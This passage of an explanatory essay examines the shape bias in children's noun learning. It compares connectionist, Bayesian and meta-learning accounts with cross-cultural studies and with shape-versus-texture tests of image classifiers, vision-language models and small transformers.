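Nine of the ten retrained networks showed the pattern in the last row. Count nouns had linked simple solids to complex ones, and the link persisted even in a test without grammatical information.

Colunga and Smith added the grammar after the vocabulary alone had failed, so the match is weaker evidence for this explanation than a successful prediction would be. Evidence from bilinguals also counts against it. Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues report in *The origins of the shape bias* (2022) that people who speak both English and Mandarin show a shape bias when tested in English but not in Mandarin, which also lacks the count–mass distinction. If grammar had permanently changed how they represent objects, as it did in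 the networks, the language of the test shouldn't matter so much. It seems more likely that the wording of the question helps people work out whether a name refers to an object or its material.

### What the model leaves out

The network is given each object's shape as part of its input. Every ball has the same twelve-unit shape pattern, separate from its material, whereas a child has to see what an armchair and a kitchen stool have in common. Colunga and Smith defend this simplification by citing evidence that infants are sensitive to shape, material and solidity before they learn words. But infants can be sensitive to shape without being able to recognize the same shape across very different examples. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012) argue in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* that the way children recognize objects changes before the bias appears. If so, part of the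 development that leads to the shape bias happens before the point where the model starts. Later networks that learn from images also have to find the shape that different objects share.

The vocabulary is also fixed. Colunga and Smith trained each network on a list of words and then examined its biases, but did not check whether it would learn a further word faster. The model therefore covers the first three of Smith's four steps, from individual names to the second-order generalization, but not the claim that the bias speeds up later learning. They say they did not design it to describe how children learn their first nouns. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study that followed children over time and found that their attention to shape grew with the number of nouns they knew. A fuller model would have to reproduce this growth, including any effect of the bias on the next words learned.

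Another gap in the test is that Colunga and Smith present the exemplar and its matches to the network without any new name, so the bias they measure doesn't depend on naming. The control condition of the original dax experiment showed that children's bias does. The model explains how learning names could make shape stand out for solid things, but not why a child attends to shape more when someone names the thing in front of her.

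### Shape as a clue to kind

Some psychologists think that associations don't adequately explain the shape bias. In their view, children want to know what kind of thing an object is, and they use shape because it is usually a good clue. Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom, who hold this view, found in 2003 that children also attend to shape when an experimenter asks for something of the "same kind" without using a new name. Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman found that children are more likely to extend a name by shape if an experimenter introduces the object as an artifact rather than an animal. This suggests that what children are told about an object can change which properties they attend to.

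Colunga and Smith respond that "same kind" and words that describe artifacts can also become cues, just as solidity does, because they occur alongside some properties more than others. They apply the same reasoning to an experiment that Sandeep Prasada and colleagues ran with adults. Adults usually treat an accidental-looking blob as a portion of a substance, but after seeing several exact copies of the blob they treat its shape as important. This looks like reasoning about whether someone made the shape on purpose, but Colunga and Smith suggest that adults have learned that exact copies go with manufactured things.

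The danger of this reply is that it can explain almost any result by adding another association. Colunga and Smith do offer one test. If the knowledge is associative, even adults' judgments should shift gradually with a thing's solidity and the complexity of its shape, whatever the adults believe about how it came about. The function training by Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute, because the infants watched the objects being used and may have learned something about kinds as well as an association.

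Colunga and Smith also concede that their network may have little to do with the concepts of object and substance. Psychologists usually define that distinction by what can be counted, and by eight months infants keep track of the number of solid objects but not of piles of sand. Children therefore understand something of the difference well before they have any nouns to generalize from. They could still learn which property goes with which kind of name in the way the network does.

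### Does the bias come from the vocabulary?

Yucatec Mayan, a language of southern Mexico, looks like a counterexample to the vocabulary account. Its nouns work like English mass nouns, so the word for a candle, *kib*, translates as "wax", and a speaker can specify a candle by adding a phrase meaning "one long thin". Adult speakers tend to classify solid objects by material, as the account would predict. But children aged seven to nine classify them by shape, and prefer material only later. This could mean that the shape bias is innate and takes years of contrary experience to override.

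Colunga and Smith reply that what matters is how people use the words around children. If adults say *kib* mostly when talking about candles, a child will mostly hear it used for long, thin things, whatever its dictionary definition. This is plausible, but they give no recordings of everyday speech to support it. There are also no results from Yucatec children young enough to show how the bias begins.

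Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found a larger contrast among the Tsimane', an Indigenous farming people in the Bolivian Amazon. They reasoned that children surrounded by manufactured goods hear many names for things defined by shape. Tsimane' children hear more about plants and other natural things, for which colour and material can matter as much as shape. The researchers showed each child one unfamiliar solid object, named it, and asked which of three others had the same name.

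Of 30 children at a Boston museum, 60% chose the shape match, 33% the material match and 7% the colour match. Among 37 Tsimane' children of about the same age, five and a half on average, the figures were 32%, 43% and 24%. The Tsimane' children understood the task, because when an option had nothing in common with the named object, at most 10% of them chose it. Among adults, 69% chose by shape in the US, compared with 46% and 41% in two Tsimane' groups.

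Not all children, therefore, develop a strong preference for shape by school age, which is difficult to explain if the preference is a built-in rule about object names. But the study can't show that vocabulary is the cause. Each child had only one trial, and the Tsimane' wording may have left some doubt about whether the name referred to the object or to its material. The children's surroundings, their language and what adults talk about could each have produced the difference, and the researchers measured none of these.

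Differences between children who speak the same language are more specific evidence. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children’s Exploration of Solid Objects* (2022) cites studies in which children whose vocabularies depart from the usual mix of nouns don't show a shape bias. These children share a language and much of their surroundings, so the nouns they know are a likelier explanation, although a child's existing preferences could also affect which nouns she learns. For the Tsimane', the equivalent test would be to record which nouns each child knows, count how many are shape-based, and check whether that number predicts the child's choices. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest this kind of analysis for future work.

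## Meta-learning and the biases that later neural networks learn

In Smith's account, a child can extend a new name from one example, but she needs months and dozens of names to acquire the shape bias that lets her do so. This resembles meta-learning in machine learning, in which learning many tasks makes each new task quicker to learn. If each name is a task, extending one new name is the fast, inner learning, and building up the bias over many names is the slow, outer learning.

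The comparison doesn't hold for what drives the slow learning. Meta-learning methods usually train a system directly to learn new tasks quickly. One example is the matching network, an image-recognition system that Ritter, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind studied in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). At each step, the training program shows the network a few labelled images and one unlabelled image, and adjusts the network's connections to improve its guess at the missing label. The program then randomly reassigns the labels, so the network can't succeed by memorizing which label goes with which category and has to get better at learning from the examples it is shown.

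Colunga and Smith's network had no such training. It learned which names went with which things, and the shape bias was a by-product. If a matching network acquired a bias that made it worse at learning from one example, its errors would increase and further training would tend to remove the bias. Nothing in Colunga and Smith's training would remove such a bias. Toddlers may get some of both kinds of training, because a child who has heard a name once often has to guess soon afterwards whether it applies to something else.

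### Both speeds in one formula

The Bayesian model by Kemp and colleagues makes the relation between the two speeds exact. As with the bags of marbles, α is small when the members of a category are alike, and β is how common a given shape is overall. Suppose the first dax has shape *v*. The probability that the next dax has the same shape is then

(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

The formula amounts to counting observations. Before the first dax, the model in effect has α imaginary observations, divided among the possible shapes according to β. The first real dax adds one to the count for its shape and one to the total.

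With ten equally likely shapes, β is 0.1, which is the probability the model gives each shape before any example. If α is 0.1, one example raises the probability of its shape to 1.01/1.1, or about 0.92. If α is 10, one example raises it only to 2/11, or about 0.18. The fast learning is the addition of one observation, while the slow learning, the acquisition of the overhypothesis, is working out α from the categories already known.

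Kemp and colleagues gave the model a description of the toys from the 2002 training study. Like the toddlers, it preferred the shape match for both familiar and new names, slightly more strongly for familiar ones. The model also helps explain why two toys per name were enough. A single member of a category provides no information about whether its members are alike, but a second one does, and after that, seeing another category is more useful than seeing a third member. Given 64 marbles in total, the model became most confident that bags are uniform when it saw two from each of 32 bags. Kemp and colleagues suggest testing this prediction with children.

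The model differs from Smith's account in two ways. In her four steps, a child learns about particular categories before generalizing about names. But after a few examples from each of many categories, the model's conclusions about categories in general can be fairly certain while its conclusions about each one are still uncertain. The model also doesn't need names, only information about which objects belong together. It therefore predicts that the toddlers who played with same-shaped pairs without hearing names should have acquired the bias too, and they didn't. Kemp and colleagues reply that those children may not have realized that each pair was a category. This is possible, and an experimenter could check by telling children that the two toys are the same kind of thing without naming them.

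A larger version of the model also learned on its own which categories are of the same general kind. After training on two categories of solid objects and two of nonsolid substances, it categorized solids by shape and nonsolids by material. Samuelson had failed to teach toddlers a material bias alone, but this result suggests that teaching it together with a shape bias might work.

### Networks that learn from images and rewards

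Ritter and colleagues wanted to know whether a shape bias also develops in a network that has to extract shape from photographs instead of receiving it as input. They tested Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Smith supplied pictures of objects from her laboratory's experiments. For each object, the researchers measured whether Inception's internal representation was closer to that of an object with the same shape or one with the same colour.

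Inception favoured the shape match 68% of the time on Smith's pictures and 97% of the time on a set the researchers collected from the web. They then trained fifteen copies that differed only in their random starting connections. The strength of the bias varied considerably between copies and fluctuated during training, although all fifteen classified photographs about equally well. A network therefore does not need a shape bias of a particular strength to do well at naming.

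The matching network had a shape bias of 70% on Smith's pictures. It took its input from Inception, and its bias closely followed that of the copy of Inception it used. Training it directly for one-example learning made no detectable difference to the bias, which had come from ordinary training on names. That fits Colunga and Smith's view of the bias as a by-product. But the matching network had limited room to develop a bias of its own, because the researchers kept Inception fixed while they trained it.

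The bias could have come from the names in ImageNet or from the way such networks process images. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, separated these possibilities by controlling the vocabulary. Their agent moved around a simulated room, received a one-word instruction, and earned a reward for bumping into the correct one of two objects. During training, "dax" might always refer to a black pencil. The researchers then tested whether the agent took "dax" to mean a blue pencil or a black fork.

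An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, and so did an agent that had learned eight of each. An agent showed a notable shape bias only after training on twenty shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues conclude that Ritter's result probably reflects the many shape-based categories in ImageNet. They suggest that equal numbers of words favoured colour because it is easier to detect, since the agent receives colour directly in the pixels but has to work out shape.

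Hill and colleagues also found that an agent that already knew twenty words learned new ones faster than an agent that knew two. Both could already see and move around, so the difference seems to come from how many words they knew. Smith's fourth step describes this kind of acceleration. Hill and colleagues think growing biases may contribute to it, but they did not test that.

In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) tested how little training a neural network needs to acquire a shape bias. A simple network that received shape, colour and texture as separate patterns chose new objects by shape 80% of the time after three examples of each of four categories. They report that Colunga and Smith had used a hundred examples of each of ten categories. A network that worked from images needed more training, reaching 75% with six examples of each of eight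 categories. Smith's toddlers needed only two toys for each of four names, though they didn't start from scratch. When Feinman and Lake trained the image network on colour-based names instead, it acquired a colour bias from three examples of each of two categories, which supports Hill's point that colour is easier to learn.

Their last experiment tested whether the bias goes along with faster word learning, which the 2005 model had left open. They trained twenty networks on names for shapes, colours and textures in roughly the proportions of early vocabularies. Networks whose shape choices increased more also mastered more object names, with a correlation of .76. Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith had found a correlation of .81 in a 2004 study of eight toddlers.

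Like the correlations in children, the similarity can't establish what causes what. A network had "mastered" a name when it correctly labelled at least 80% of its training images for that name, which doesn't show that it could learn another name from fewer examples. The direct experiment is easier to run on networks than on toddlers. Researchers could give some networks the bias first and compare how fast they and the others learn new names. Feinman and Lake proposed something like this for large image classifiers as future work.

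### Shape against texture in current models

Ritter's tests set shape against colour, and image classifiers look quite different when the competitor is texture. The standard test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. As *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) defines it, the shape-bias score is

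shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The score leaves out pictures that the network classifies by neither shape nor texture. If the network classifies 30 of the remaining pictures by shape and 70 by texture, it scores 0.3. People mostly go by shape, but *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard classifiers such as ResNet-50 choose texture 70–80% of the time.

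These classifiers have learned a thousand names and still prefer texture. In Smith's training study and in Colunga and Smith's simulations, an object's material didn't help predict its name. But in photographs, elephant skin is a good clue to "elephant", and it may be easier for a network to learn than the outline. Learning names probably draws a network towards whichever property predicts them most easily. That is close to Smith's general mechanism, but it means that learning names doesn't guarantee a shape bias.

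Some newer training methods reduce networks' preference for texture. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses silhouettes to direct a network towards outlines, which increases its reliance on shape. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), guiding the training of image networks with language makes them rely much more on shape.

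The exact scores should be read with some caution. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that when people were asked to identify the textures in the standard pictures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. A network that misses an ambiguous texture may look more shape-biased than it is. The visual anagrams study also found that removing the texture from the background raises a network's score even though the object's shape stays the same.

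None of these tests involves learning a new name. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the original dax experiment in *Would you still call this Dax?*. They showed an object with an invented name to five vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Then they showed the models an altered version and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty adults rated a sample of the same pairs.

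Adding parts, removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, for both people and models. Changing the colour had almost no effect on most models' ratings. But the models extended names much too freely. Halfway through the series of alterations, people's average rating for objects with missing parts or deformed shapes had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. When the researchers showed one model pairs of completely different objects, it accepted the same name for both in 30% of cases.

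So these models have something like a shape bias for new names, but lack the child's sense of where a category ends. A forced choice between a shape match and a material match would have given stronger evidence, because removing a leg and changing a surface aren't necessarily changes of the same size. The study also had no condition without a name, so we can't tell from it whether the models' preference depends on naming, as children's does. The five models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are much weaker than the strongest ones now available.

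### Can a language model learn the bias from text?

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) argues that ordinary training on text doesn't produce an overhypothesis. Cacioli trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next word in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." In this invented language, "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. Every blicket is mundi, but blickets vary in colour and texture. Each of the other 31 nouns also has a fixed shape and varying colour and texture.

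The networks scored 100% when choosing between the right and wrong shape words for nouns they had learned. For new nouns, they scored 50–52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cacioli concludes that they had memorized individual pairs of nouns and shape words without learning that nouns group objects by shape.

The scores for new nouns don't support that conclusion. In the test, a network had to choose between two shape words for a noun it had never encountered, without being given any example. A child with a perfect shape bias couldn't say what shape a dax is before seeing one. In Kemp's model, the probability of each shape before the first example is β, regardless of α, so a learner that had fully acquired the overhypothesis would also score 50%.

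A second test gave the network one example first, which is closer to the child's task. After the network read "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", the average rank of the correct shape word for "zull" improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But the example helped almost as much when the test asked about a different new noun, for which the average rank was 4.33. The network had apparently become more likely to repeat a recent shape word, without connecting that word to "zull".

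This is better evidence of a failure, but it is also limited because the model could barely distinguish the new nouns from each other. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and it had never adjusted the numbers for these nouns. As a result, its internal states for different new nouns were nearly identical, with a similarity of .999 out of 1. A network that can't distinguish "zull" from another new noun will treat them alike even if it has learned that nouns name objects by shape. Cacioli found that the states became distinct when the new nouns were given numbers from trained nouns, so a fairer test would use those numbers. It would also check whether one example makes the network repeat the shape word more than the colour and texture words.

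In the most telling version, some nouns named objects by texture instead of shape. The networks chose correctly 98–100% of the time when given the usual sentence pattern, but only 14–24% with the noun alone. They seem to have learned which kind of word fits which sentence, but little about which property goes with which noun. Cacioli acknowledges that such repetitive sentences may encourage this shortcut and that more varied text might give a different result.

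Cacioli contrasts these networks with those in a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who used meta-learning to train transformers on many different small grammars. Their networks learned to combine words systematically and acquired some human-like biases, including mutual exclusivity. The study shows that training networks directly to learn quickly can produce these results, but not that such training is necessary. Cacioli's experiments leave open whether a shape bias can emerge as a by-product of learning from text.

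### Smith on machine learning

Smith has compared children with machines herself, mainly to argue about training data. In *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, Smith and Slone (2017) describe a two-year-old who sees one green John Deere tractor working, hears its name, and from then on recognizes tractors of all kinds. They call this one-shot learning and say the child acquired the ability by slowly learning her first names for things. They wrote of the machine vision of the time, "There is no learning to learn that shifts the very nature of learning itself."

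That claim was already too sweeping in 2017, because matching networks could learn from single examples after long training. It is even less accurate now that general-purpose models can learn a new name from one picture. Smith and Slone did cite Ritter's study as a possible exception and recommended more experiments of that kind. The machine-learning approaches they highlight include ordering the training examples and using curiosity to choose the next problem. They do not present the shape bias as a case of meta-learning; Lake and Cacioli come closer to doing so.

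Smith and Slone think children can learn a new thing from one example partly because of what they see. Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that infants see a few things very often and most things rarely. In the first year, three people account for about 80% of the faces in view. Later, toddlers hold objects close and turn them around, so a single object fills their view and they see it from many angles. Image networks of the same kind learned better from pictures taken by toddlers' cameras than from pictures taken by their parents' cameras. Smith and Slone suggest that learning a few things thoroughly may prepare a child to learn others from one example.

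According to APS's *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don’t?*, Smith was confident in a 2018 address that machines could become one-shot learners if researchers trained them on images from infants' cameras. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) summarizes her talk at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, where she emphasized that infants control what they see and that their experience comes in a helpful order and in connected episodes. On the Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4*, she called training data the "biggest fail point" of current AI and described an experiment in which networks learned names for objects and actions better if they had first seen infants' images in the order infants saw them, rather than in reverse or random order.

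Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, reported less encouraging results on the same podcast. When his laboratory trained networks on videos from children's homes, performance improved only slowly with more data. A child may see the same dog every day and still recognize other dogs, but a network trained on that child's videos does much worse. Frank thinks the networks could be missing a body, social interaction or something built in. Smith's emphasis on control also suggests that recordings of a child's experience may suit her own learning better than a network's, because what she looks at next depends on what she already knows, while the network can't choose what to look at.
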